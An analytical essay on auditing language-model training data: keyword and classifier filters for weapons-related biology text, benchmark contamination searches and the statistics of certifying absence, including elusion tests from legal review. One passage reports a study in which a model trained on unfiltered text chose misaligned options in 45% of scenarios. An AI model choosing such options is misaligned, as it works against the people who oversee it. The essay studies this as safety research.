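The *Deep Ignorance* pipeline used the 6,178-term list for the stage that required less compute. Of about 410 million pretraining documents, 8.42% (roughly 35 million) contained at least two of the terms. The stage that required more compute used a classifier based on ModernBERT-Large, a relatively small language model, which the researchers trained on 198,184 labelled documents. ModernBERT can read 8,192 tokens at a time, so the pipeline split longer documents into chunks and flagged a document if any chunk scored above the threshold.

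The threshold was 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that setting, the pipeline removed 4.96% of the documents for the final phase of pretraining, which uses a smaller set of higher-quality text. At 0.5, it removed only 2.02%. A certificate that gives the type of classifier but not its threshold therefore omits an important setting.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, using different combinations of these filters. They tested the models on questions about biology relevant to weapons, in two formats. For the multiple-choice test, they removed every question that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone. In the other format, the model never saw the options together, and its answer was the one it assigned the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on either test. The last column below shows results on MMLU,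 a broad test of general knowledge.

| Filter | Removed, main phase | Removed, final phase | Weapons-related biology, multiple choice | Weapons-related biology, options unseen | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keyword list throughout | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keyword list, with classifier added in final phase | 8.42% | 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

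The filtered models scored at about chance when they couldn't see the answer options. They still scored about ten points above chance on multiple choice, which might reflect leftover knowledge or just skill at multiple-choice tests.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on threat-related papers. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of the other methods. But the filtered models could still understand the facts they lacked, and could use them when a question came with a passage containing the answer.

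Filtering may work less well for behaviour than for knowledge. In earlier studies, removing toxic text from pretraining data sometimes produced models that were easier to provoke into harmful answers. The researchers suspect that filtering suppresses precise facts, which appear in few documents, better than tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without any specific knowledge. If they are right, the results for biology are weak evidence that a similar filter would keep a model from learning a preference or a deceptive habit.

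In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) got a much less durable result from filtering alone. They ranked documents by medical content, removed the top 20% of the corpus by tokens, and trained a model with about 1 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. With their own method, which also trains the model to get worse at predicting some of the removed text, matching the unfiltered model took about 2.1 million tokens. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since Glarou and Jaggi used smaller models and measured text prediction, not question answering. Still, resistance to fine-tuning evidently depends on much more than whether the data was filtered.

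### Tests that share the filter's blind spots

The *Deep Ignorance* keyword list had a recall of about 98% on two test sets, with a precision of 58% on one and 44% on the other. The recall is less reassuring than it looks.

All the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, and the researchers recognised that a filter built from them might miss the same knowledge in a news story or a lecture. They had a model rewrite each threat-related paper as an article, a lecture and an exam, and used both the papers and the rewrites for training and testing. They kept all versions of a paper together in either the training set or the test set. But they told the model to keep all the technical terminology in the articles and lectures. The rewrites therefore tested the keyword list on new formats with much the same vocabulary, which such a list handles easily.

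For the second test set, the researchers added web documents that Llama had labelled, 1,027 of them threat-related and 6,637 harmless. They had asked Llama to label only documents that the keyword list had already flagged, so the added documents couldn't show whether the list misses threat-related web text.

The published figures fit this explanation. The first test set had 9,782 threat-related documents, and a recall of 98.02% means the list missed about 194. The second had 10,809, and a recall of 98.21% again means about 194. Adding the web documents raised recall slightly without testing it, and lowered precision because all 6,637 harmless web documents counted as false alarms.

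The list's recall on ordinary web text is therefore unknown. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure their filters' accuracy on the real training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too hard. They argue that recall must have been high enough, since the models trained on filtered data scored close to chance. That is reasonable evidence about the models, but it doesn't show how many target documents remained, because a model can fail a test after reading a few documents on the subject. Estimating that number would require labelling a random sample of the documents the filter passed.

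Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents, of which 230 showed AI or other intelligent non-human beings in conflict with people. They designed their keyword list to catch all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data. Perfect recall on those 230 therefore doesn't show how well the list performs on other documents. They also found many of their examples by searching for web pages with science-fiction terms. A story about a menacing machine that used none of those terms was unlikely to be among the 230 and more likely to get past the list.

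Their experiment could tolerate a filter that missed some documents. The model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned option in 45% of test scenarios, compared with 31% for the model trained on filtered text. Any stories about evil AI that survived the filter would have made the two models more alike, so they probably reduced the difference rather than creating it.

An evaluation can also repeat the filter's errors. Glarou and Jaggi used one classifier to filter the training data and to sort some of their evaluation text into medical and general. If it failed to recognise nursing diaries as medical, for instance, the diaries would stay in the training data and count as general text in the evaluation, so the results would not reveal the mistake. They also tested their models on papers from PubMed, a medical database, and this test doesn't depend on the classifier's labels.

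### Two judges can make the same mistake

A second judge is useful only if it catches what the first one misses. Del Pinal and colleagues used two models, Claude and Gemini, to screen harassment prompts, and each judged every prompt separately. The models also screened 700 prompts about illegal acts for misinformation and flagged none. Del Pinal and colleagues took this as confirmation that the two subjects are far apart.

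They may be right, but both judges may also have used a narrow definition. For example, a request for help with fraud could easily involve spreading false claims. Whether that counts as misinformation is a matter of judgement, and two judges who both think it doesn't will agree perfectly.

The effect of shared errors is easy to calculate. If each judge misses a share *m* of target documents, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

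m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two judges each miss 10% of related examples and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, both would miss 5.5%, and with perfect correlation the second judge would add nothing. Independence isn't a safe assumption for two language models that learned from much of the same web text and apply the same definition. Without a measured error rate for the pair, agreement between two judges doesn't justify the word "guarantees", which Del Pinal and colleagues used for their screening.

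An auditor could measure the error rate by hiding known target documents among the others and counting how many both judges miss. Someone who hasn't seen the judges' instructions should write the planted documents, because otherwise these documents will tend to match the definition too neatly.

### What each method misses

The table shows how the four methods would probably handle different versions of the information about Marta.

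| Version | Keyword list | Embedding search | Classifier | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Marta likes barn owls best." | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |
| The original passage | Misses it | Finds it at a low threshold | Depends on its training examples | Finds it |
| The original passage in German | Misses it | Finds it if the embeddings cover German | Likely to miss it if trained only on English | Finds it |
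| The original passage inside a very long article | Misses it | Misses it unless it searches chunks | May find it if it reads chunks | May overlook it |
| "Night shift for me, every time," said Marta, whose club calls owls "the night shift" | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it unless it knows the nickname |

Synonyms are mainly a problem for keyword lists, but translation defeats any method built for a single language. An auditor also can't assume that a classifier will ignore languages it doesn't know. The *Deep Ignorance* classifier, trained only on English, removed a set of French translation exercises, including one about monitoring droughts. The researchers suggest that unfamiliar text like this may have caused false alarms.

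Euphemism is the hardest case, because the meaning isn't in the document. A judge could connect "the night shift" to the club only with information from elsewhere. People who want to avoid moderation deliberately invent such terms, so a list of euphemisms will be out of date within a year.

Dividing documents into chunks helps with long texts but creates two problems. First, a boundary might separate the sentence about sponsoring a bird from the one about the heart-shaped face, leaving neither chunk with enough information. Overlapping the chunks reduces this risk. Second, every chunk is another chance for a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of harmless documents with 20 chunks. Long documents are then much more likely to be removed from the training data than short ones.

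### The cost of removing too much

C4, a corpus that Google built from web pages in 2019, is a well-known example of the damage a crude word list can do. Google discarded every page that contained a word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) found that this filter disproportionately removed text by and about minority groups.

Later filters are more elaborate but still remove a lot of harmless text. Of about 75,000 web documents that the *Deep Ignorance* keyword list had flagged, Llama labelled only about 11% as threat-related. If that sample was typical, roughly eight out of nine web documents that the list removed were harmless. The two-stage pipeline also mistakenly removed an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that COVID had cut short, a news report on oil prices and a programmer's question about how to protect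 source code from copying.

Using the keyword list throughout reduced the general knowledge score by only 1.7 percentage points, and adding the classifier in the final phase recovered nearly all of that. Removing individual tokens, as Rathi and Radford did with medical text, is another way to reduce this loss.

But an average score can hide a loss in one subject. Tice and colleagues' list removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including many about software, biology and the military. They replaced these with extra copies of other documents, so both models trained on the same amount of text. However, the filtered model also trained on less text about war and computing, which could explain part of the fall from 45% to 31%. A control model trained without a similar set of documents on war and computing, but with the stories about AI, would help separate the two explanations.

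## What research on benchmark contamination has found

The *Deep Ignorance* researchers could not measure their filter's recall on ordinary web text because nobody has a list of the web pages that contain threat-related knowledge. Benchmark questions are easier to search for because a benchmark is a finite list, so researchers can look for each item and report what share they found. They can also hide disguised copies of the items among other documents and count how many the search misses, or train a model on the copies and measure how much its score rises. This makes research on benchmark contamination the best-documented attempt to certify that something is absent from training data, though so far it has mostly shown how easily such certificates can be wrong.

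### From matching words to matching tasks

OpenAI tried to clean the training data of GPT-3, its 2020 language model, by searching for 13-grams (runs of 13 consecutive words or tokens) that also appeared in benchmarks. A bug in the filter left some of the overlapping text in place, and OpenAI said in its paper that retraining would have cost too much. It instead set aside the benchmark questions that overlapped with the training data and checked whether the scores changed.

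A search for 13-grams can't find a reworded question. In 2023, Yang and colleagues rephrased benchmark questions and showed that the new versions passed overlap checks. A model with 13 billion parameters still scored higher after training on them.

Most developers still relied on string matching. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) reviewed the decontamination methods that developers had disclosed for nine models, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. For eight, the developers named only exact-text matching, usually of n-grams of 10 to 20 tokens. For the ninth, Gemini 2.5, Google mentioned a semantic check but gave no details.

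### Duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3

Spiesberger and colleagues then searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its data. By their definition, a training item is a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. The two can be worded differently, and the training item can be more general.

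One problem in MBPP, a benchmark of beginner programming exercises, is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The training data contains an exercise to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. The two look quite different, but a program that finds the largest sum also solves the MBPP problem if each 0 counts as 1 and each 1 as −1.

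Spiesberger and colleagues sorted 1,150 duplicates of problems from CodeForces, a set of harder competition programming problems. In 63%, the training item was a different problem that the same algorithm solves. About 15% repeated the test problem almost word for word, and 10% paraphrased it.

This definition is so broad that an algorithms textbook would contaminate most programming exams. It suits a claim that a model has never practised a certain kind of problem, but it is stricter than necessary for a claim that the model has never seen the exam questions.

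The search covered about 260 gigabytes of text, made up of all the data from Olmo 3's later training stages and a random 1% of its pretraining data. For each test problem, the search used embeddings to find the most similar 0.1% of texts in each of five datasets, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged 100 of them. A stronger Gemini model rechecked the pairs that Flash flagged. The judges were necessary because similarity alone did not reliably identify duplicates. Even among pairs with a similarity above 0.8, only 60% to 85% were duplicates.

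Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the 468 CodeForces problems. The MBPP result isn't very surprising, since almost any large collection of code includes a function that computes the volume of a sphere or picks the even numbers out of a list. The CodeForces result is more worrying. A deeper search would probably raise that figure, because only 28.4% of the problems had a duplicate as their closest match, and the other duplicates turned up further down the list.

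To measure the judge's errors, the researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand. The judge identified at least 96% of the pairs in which both texts set the same task. It did worse when the test problem was a special case of the training problem, missing 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the non-duplicate pairs.

Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that their figures are lower bounds, but false alarms raise such figures, especially a statistic like "at least one duplicate". The judge flagged 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs. If its errors were independent, a problem with 100 unrelated candidates would have a 99% chance (1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one false match. False alarms probably don't explain the MBPP result, because a second model rechecked the matches and about 90% of the problems already had a duplicate among their closest matches.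 Without a second check, an auditor who reports this kind of statistic could easily find contamination in nearly every problem, even if there were none.

The researchers also ran the duplicates through the methods that developers use to clean training data.

| Method | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's match of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's match of 13-grams | 6.09% | 0.10% |
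| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No single method removed more than about 6.5%. The comparison is a little unfair because the Allen Institute had already cleaned the data by matching n-grams, which probably removed some of the easiest cases. Even so, a clean result from any of these methods is almost no evidence that semantic duplicates are absent.

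Exact copies had survived, too. ZebraLogic is a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles on which the Allen Institute had reported Olmo 3's score. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the puzzles, word for word, in a dataset that the institute had released and used for reinforcement learning, a late training stage that rewards good answers. The model's score had risen from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, probably because of the copied puzzles. The institute has since corrected the mistake. Outsiders could catch it only because the data was public, so it would be unfair to assume that Olmo 3 is more contaminated than models with secret training data.

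### How much duplicates raise a score

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues took 250 murder mysteries from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. They generated new versions of each mystery that told a different story but required the same reasoning to identify the murderer. They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the new versions of half the mysteries, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, and tested the model on the original mysteries from both halves. They did much the same with MBPP. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

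| Training data | MuSR, half with duplicates | MuSR, other half | MBPP, half with duplicates | MBPP, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

Without any fine-tuning, the model scored 66.0% on MuSR and 46.4% on MBPP.

The most important control used texts from Olmo 3's training data that were not duplicates of the test items but had the closest embeddings to them. Fine-tuning on these texts gave scores of 68.6% or 65.3% on MuSR, depending on the source dataset, and 48.8% on MBPP, none clearly different from the score without fine-tuning. On ZebraLogic, fine-tuning on similar texts lowered the score from 36.9% to 22.9%. Similarity to a test is therefore not enough to raise a score, and a filter that removed all similar text would discard a lot of harmless text.

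For MuSR, though, this control is weaker than it looks, because the data contained no mysteries of this kind and even the closest texts had a similarity of only about 0.4. A better comparison would be new mysteries from the same generator that duplicate none of the test items. Training on these would probably raise scores too, because training on versions of half the mysteries helped just as much with the other half. Part of the gain also came from the quality of the worked solutions. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote them, the model scored about 82% instead of 86% or 87%.

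The researchers use "shallow generalization" to mean gains that reach the rest of a benchmark but not related benchmarks. Their evidence that the gains stop there is thin. Training on MuSR duplicates left the score on another set of detective stories at about 28%, but random guessing would give 24%, so that test could hardly have detected a modest improvement. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP did raise the score on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

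In these experiments, duplicates made up all of the training data. To find a more realistic proportion, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how common duplicates are. About 40% of the 0.1% of texts most similar to an MBPP problem were duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 texts. They then took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each mystery. After ten passes through this data, each of three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 mysteries than the same model trained only on ordinary examples.

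The researchers' "natural rate" of 4 in 10,000 is natural only for MBPP, whose exercises are widespread, but they applied it to MuSR, which had no duplicates in the data they searched. Because 125 mysteries had duplicates at the same time, murder mysteries made up 5% of the training examples. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the comparison model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. The experiment is good evidence that a small share of duplicates in a fine-tuning set can raise a score considerably, but it is not evidence that any published MuSR score is inflated.

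### How developers checked their data in late 2026

The Institute of Foundation Models' *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models and their training data. The developers searched all the training data for runs of eight tokens that also appeared in a benchmark, extended each match as far as it would go, and gave more weight to rare sequences. They removed 88,625 documents that matched the benchmarks on which they report results, with two datasets still to finish. They state that the search will not find paraphrased or translated benchmark items.

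This gap is serious for these models because so much of their training text was generated by other models. The Institute of Foundation Models generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining. It also used Nemotron-CC, a public web dataset. About three quarters of the tokens it kept from that dataset are rephrasings, translations into English, and question-and-answer pairs that a model wrote from web pages. If one of those pages quoted a benchmark question, the model could have paraphrased it, and the search would miss the paraphrase even though it would have found an exact copy.

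NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a more thorough procedure for the data used after pretraining. It compares each training sample with every question in 30 benchmarks, using both n-grams and embeddings. Claude Opus 4.6 then judges how much of an unfair advantage each of the closest matches would give a model. The procedure removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data, and these matched 6% of the benchmark questions. Some of the removed samples were mathematics problems translated into Chinese, with the final question changed to ask for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator, so an n-gram search would have had almost nothing to match.

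That 6% can't be compared directly with the 75.9% for CodeForces. NVIDIA checked different benchmarks and removed only samples the judge rated as severe cases, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues counted any problem that supplied the necessary algorithm.

NVIDIA also measured how much each method misses. It altered every question in two benchmarks in 13 ways, from typing errors to translation, and mixed the altered versions with questions from other benchmarks on similar subjects. It used different models to write and judge the paraphrases, so the judge could not rely on recognising its own writing. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, n-gram matching found 26.3% of the altered questions, embeddings 61.2% and the judge 87.5%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the judge found 79.1%. Across both tests, the judge wrongly flagged one of 12,763 unrelated questions.

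The next table shows the share of altered questions that the three methods found between them, for four kinds of alteration.

| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| More general version of the problem | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| Random words deleted | 67.1% | 55.3% |

Some of these misses hardly matter, because heavy deletion can leave a text that nobody could connect with the original question. The weaker results for generalised problems are more concerning, because most of the CodeForces duplicates in Olmo 3's data shared an algorithm with the test problem but not its story or wording, and these are probably at least as hard to spot as generalised problems.

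Recall on the real training data is probably lower than in this test. The judge checks a shortlist of about two dozen samples per question, and NVIDIA acknowledges that the procedure keeps any contaminated sample that isn't on the shortlist. A common exercise could easily have more than two dozen duplicates. The procedure also compares only problem statements, so it can miss an answer that appears without its question.

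### Tests on the model instead of the data

Most companies don't release their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in the model. OpenAI did this by questioning models about programming problems. Oren and colleagues had devised a more rigorous test in 2023, based on the order of the questions in a benchmark file. This order is usually arbitrary, so a model that gives it a higher probability than shuffled orders may have learned it by training on the file.

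The tester joins the questions into one long text in their published order and records the log-probability that the model assigns to it. The tester then shuffles the questions many times and records the log-probability of each shuffled text. If the model has never seen the file, the published order is just another random order, and it is equally likely to rank anywhere among them. Suppose there are *m* shuffles, and *k* of them score at least as high as the published order. The p-value is

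p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than each of 99 random shuffles, for example, p is 1/100. A model that was not trained on the file would produce a result this extreme only 1% of the time. This calculation is valid however the model assigns probabilities, but only if the published order is arbitrary. If the questions were sorted from easy to hard, even a model that was not trained on the file might assign that order a higher probability because it makes more sense.

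Braun (2026) points out in *Excess Separability* that the test can detect a benchmark only if the model trained on it as a file. It misses paraphrases, copies in a different format, and questions that appeared separately in the training data. A model could have trained on every question in a benchmark, each from a different web page, without any trace of the published order.

The p-value also only limits how often the test flags a clean model. Certifying absence requires knowing how often the test clears a contaminated model, which depends on how many copies of the benchmark the model was trained on and how much it memorized.

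Researchers can check a contamination test by running it on models that were contaminated on purpose. Braun did this with a probe, a simple classifier meant to detect signs of familiarity in a model's internal activity. The probe found no reliable sign of contamination in models known to have trained on the test items. If Braun had tested only ordinary models, the same result could have been mistaken for evidence that they were clean.

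Song, An and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, tested for contamination using models' answers. They had copies of a model garble 100 benchmark questions by deleting information and adding noise, then gave the garbled versions to another copy to answer. Several models sometimes did better this way than when a single copy passed the question on intact. Song and colleagues suggest that the fragments triggered the models' memory of the benchmark. That is possible, but several imperfect versions of a question might also help a model that had never seen the benchmark, for example by drawing its attention to different details.

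### A trait has no list of items

Some of these methods apply directly to traits. An auditor searching a training set for a preference for owls can plant altered examples, as NVIDIA did, to measure what the search misses. If training on the suspect text makes a model prefer owls, the auditor can train on a control set of texts that discuss owls without expressing a preference, to test whether the subject alone caused the effect.

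The functional definition of a duplicate corresponds to the "no effect" claim about traits, but it is much easier to apply. The solution to one programming problem either solves another or doesn't, and a person can often check by running the code. The only way to check whether a story about a woman who visits an owl sanctuary every week would make a model prefer owls is to train a model on it.

The greater difficulty is that nobody can list all the ways of expressing a preference for owls. Spiesberger and colleagues could report duplicates for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems because there are exactly 468 of them. A trait has no such total from which to calculate a percentage. An auditor can report recall on planted examples, but this covers only the kinds somebody thought to plant. The search is limited in the same way, because the auditor has to invent the queries, whereas benchmark questions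 can be used as queries directly.

The order test has no equivalent for traits, because traits have no published order to shuffle. OpenAI's remedy for GPT-3, scoring the model on the questions it had not seen, has no equivalent either. The makers of a contaminated benchmark can write new questions, but a researcher who finds a preference for owls in the training data can't replace it with a new preference for owls that the model has never encountered. The usual remedy is therefore to remove the text and train again.

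An auditor can use the test for the trait to get a finite list of items to search for. If a researcher measures a preference for owls with 200 questions, the auditor can search the training set for those questions and their duplicates. This is worth doing because it makes it less likely that the model memorised its answers. But in the MuSR experiment, training on duplicates of half the mysteries raised the score just as much on the other half, which had no duplicates in the training data. A model could likewise learn to prefer owls from conversations that duplicate none of the 200 questions.

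## How many missed documents an audit can rule out

An auditor can put an upper limit on how many target documents remain by reading a random sample of the documents the audit passed as clean. This works even without a list of every way to express the trait, because every remaining target document is equally likely to be drawn, whatever its wording.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a share *p* of the passed documents are target documents, and an auditor reads *n* of the passed documents, chosen at random. Each is harmless with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all of them are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor finds the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, and rules out anything larger:

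(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were then claiming to have had no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a certain complication can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that its rate is below about 1%.

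Here "95% confidence" means that if the true share of target documents were above 3/n, a random sample of n documents would contain at least one of them at least 95% of the time. The limit is an upper bound, not an estimate, so the true number could be zero. The table applies this limit to 400 million passed documents.

| Documents read, all harmless | Upper limit on prevalence | Target documents that could remain |
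|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 1.2 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 120,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 12,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 400 |

*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus et al., 2024) assumes that a person can review about 300 documents a day. At that speed, the second row would take one reader a month and the last row 27 years.

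If the sample contains a target document, the auditor can't discard it and report the rest as clean. Finding one raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and finding two raises it to 6.3/n. If an auditor found one in a sample of 10,000, the full set of 400 million could therefore contain up to 190,000 target documents.

### Ruling out the last document

The chance that a random sample includes a particular document equals the fraction of the corpus sampled. To have a 95% chance of catching a single remaining target document, an auditor would have to read 95% of the corpus, or 380 million of the 400 million documents.

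The required sample shrinks quickly if the auditor can tolerate a few missed target documents. If *R* target documents remain, a sample that covers a share *f* of the corpus misses all of them with probability about (1 − f)^R. Setting this probability to 5% gives f = 1 − 0.05^(1/R).

| To rule out this many or more | Share to read | Documents to read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 380 million |
| 2 | 78% | 311 million |
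| 10 | 26% | 104 million |
| 100 | 3% | 12 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.2 million |

*Missing data as data* gives a similar example about crime. If 99% of a city's residents report no burglaries, burglary there is at least rare, but the same report from 10% of residents is much weaker evidence.

### Readers who miss things

The rule of three assumes that the reader recognises every target document. If the reader recognises only a share *s*, a randomly chosen document is a recognisable target with probability p × s, and the limit becomes

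p ≈ 3 / (n × s)

Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a study that gives a realistic value for *s*. In 2026 the law firm Redgrave had an expert read 1,000 documents from a public archive about opioid marketing, and the expert marked 73 as relevant to a legal question. Redgrave then showed the expert 151 documents that an AI reviewer had flagged and the expert had not, along with the AI's reasons. The expert changed ten of those decisions.

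If all ten changes were right, the expert had recognised at most 73 of 83 relevant documents, or 88%. This is an upper limit because nobody rechecked the documents that both the expert and the AI had passed over. The share would be higher if some of the changes were wrong, and they may have been, since Cameron points out that no second expert judged whether the AI had corrected the first one or just persuaded him.

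If a reader recognises 88% of target documents, a clean sample of 10,000 allows for up to 136,000 targets in 400 million documents. If the reader recognises half, it allows for up to 240,000. If the targets are lists of numbers written by an owl-loving chatbot, *s* is zero and there is no upper limit, because the reader would pass every document even after reading all 400 million.

### What a recall figure leaves behind

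An audit's recall can sound reassuring until somebody multiplies it by the size of the corpus:

remaining targets = documents × prevalence × (1 − recall)

The pretraining corpus in *Deep Ignorance* had 409,935,485 documents. The paper's keyword list had a recall of 98.21% on test documents, which were mostly scientific papers and rewrites of them. If 1% of the corpus was threat-related and the list had the same recall on web pages, it would miss about 73,000 threat-related documents.

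The 1% prevalence is assumed but plausible. The list flagged 8.42% of the corpus, and Llama classified about 11% of a sample of flagged web documents as threat-related, which comes to a little under 1% of the corpus. Llama was instructed to count borderline cases, so the true figure may be lower. At a prevalence of 0.1%, about 7,300 documents would remain.

Random sampling could easily miss this. If 73,000 of the 375 million documents that the list passed were targets, they would make up about one in 5,100. Someone who read 10,000 of these documents at random would find two targets on average, and would have about a one in seven chance of finding none.

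Recall figures also carry sampling error, because they come from a limited number of test documents. An audit with true recall *r* will find all of *k* randomly chosen targets with probability rᵏ. Setting r²³⁰ to 0.05 gives r = 98.7%, so an audit that finds all 230 test documents has a recall of at least 98.7%, with 95% confidence. To support a recall of at least 99.9% at the same confidence, it would have to find all of about 3,000 test documents.

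Tice and colleagues can't claim this limit for their result of 230 out of 230, because they built their keyword list around those documents. They would need the same result on 230 new documents, and it would hold only for documents like those tested.

A test set can also provide much less independent evidence than its size suggests. In the larger *Deep Ignorance* test set, 7,338 of the 10,809 threat-related documents were rewrites of 2,444 papers, and a list that catches a paper will usually catch its rewrites.

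Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, calculated limits for searches that miss some of the test documents. These three results support nearly the same claim:

| Known targets | Found | Recall in the test | Lower limit on true recall (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% | 80.7% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 80.1% |
| 457 | 380 | 83.2% | 80.0% |

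When targets are rare, a recall test can give a tighter limit than a clean sample. If an audit finds 1,000 target documents with a recall of at least 98.7%, it has missed at most about 13. A clean sample of 10,000 from 400 million documents allows for 120,000. But the limit of 13 depends on the test documents resembling the real ones. The clean sample doesn't need that assumption, but it does need a reader who can recognise any target documents in it.

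### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers have long experience with this problem. In many lawsuits, each side has to search its own files for documents the other side has requested. The requesting side can't see what was left out, so it has to rely on evidence about the search. To save time, many firms use technology-assisted review, in which software learns from reviewers' decisions and ranks the remaining documents by likely relevance.

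Searchers are poor judges of their own recall. O'Halloran and colleagues cite a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which experienced searchers stopped when they believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents, but they had actually found 20%.

A common check is the elusion test. Someone reads a random sample of the documents that the search did not flag and counts the relevant ones. The elusion rate is the share of the sample that is relevant. Multiplying it by the total number of unflagged documents gives an estimate of how many relevant documents the search missed.

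A low elusion rate doesn't show that a search worked. If one document in 10,000 is a target, an audit that finds nothing at all has an elusion rate of 0.01%. In the Redgrave study, a team of 24 people using ranking software had an elusion rate of 3%, and the AI reviewer had 1%. Keeling, in *Results Are In*, reports that their recall was 64% and 88%. (Keeling is one of the study's authors, writing on the website of the company that sells the AI reviewer.)

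Elusion gives a useful lower limit on recall only if the audit has found many targets. The clean sample of 10,000 from 400 million passed documents allows for up to 120,000 misses. Recall would therefore be at least 97% if the audit had already found 4 million targets, but could be as low as 8% if it had found 10,000.

The alternative is to draw a random sample from the whole collection and check what share of the targets in it the search found. This takes a lot of reading when targets are rare. In one collection of Reuters news stories that Lewis and colleagues used, about one story in 410 was about Algeria, so an auditor would have to read around 5,700 stories to find 14 of them. If one document in a million were a target, finding 14 would take about 14 million documents. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists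 in electronic evidence, works through a case that needs between 9,500 and 38,000 documents to estimate recall within five percentage points. It argues that reading so many rarely makes sense, and relies on elusion testing instead.

Elusion tests also miss relevant documents that a reviewer read and wrongly rejected, because they usually cover only documents that no person reviewed. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* illustrates this with an invented collection of 5 million documents.

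| Group | Documents | Relevant in a random sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by reviewers | 250,000 | 450 of 500 | 225,000 |
| Rejected by reviewers | 750,000 | 200 of 500 | 300,000 |
| Never reviewed | 4,000,000 | 40 of 2,000 | 80,000 |

Someone who samples only the last group estimates 80,000 missed documents, assumes all 250,000 accepted documents are relevant, and calculates a recall of 76%. Sampling all three groups shows that the search found 225,000 of 605,000 relevant documents, a recall of 37%.

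Real reviews have shown equally large gaps. The Redgrave team estimated recall at 100% from its own elusion test, but the expert's random sample showed 64%. O'Halloran and colleagues tested commercial software on documents from an Irish lawsuit. For one group of requests, the elusion test gave a recall of 91%, while sampling every group gave 55%. Two of them had developed a competing tool, but their criticism of the elusion test doesn't depend on which tool is better.

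Some judges now refuse to accept the elusion test alone. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) describes a dispute over insulin prices in which the defendant, Express Scripts, had to defend its plan for checking its search. Judge Rukhsanah Singh ordered the company to sample from the full set of documents.

Suppose a pipeline uses a keyword list to select candidate documents and a classifier to clear some of them, and the cleared candidates go back into the training data. An auditor who samples only the documents without keywords will never see target documents that the classifier wrongly cleared, although target documents are probably most common among the cleared candidates.

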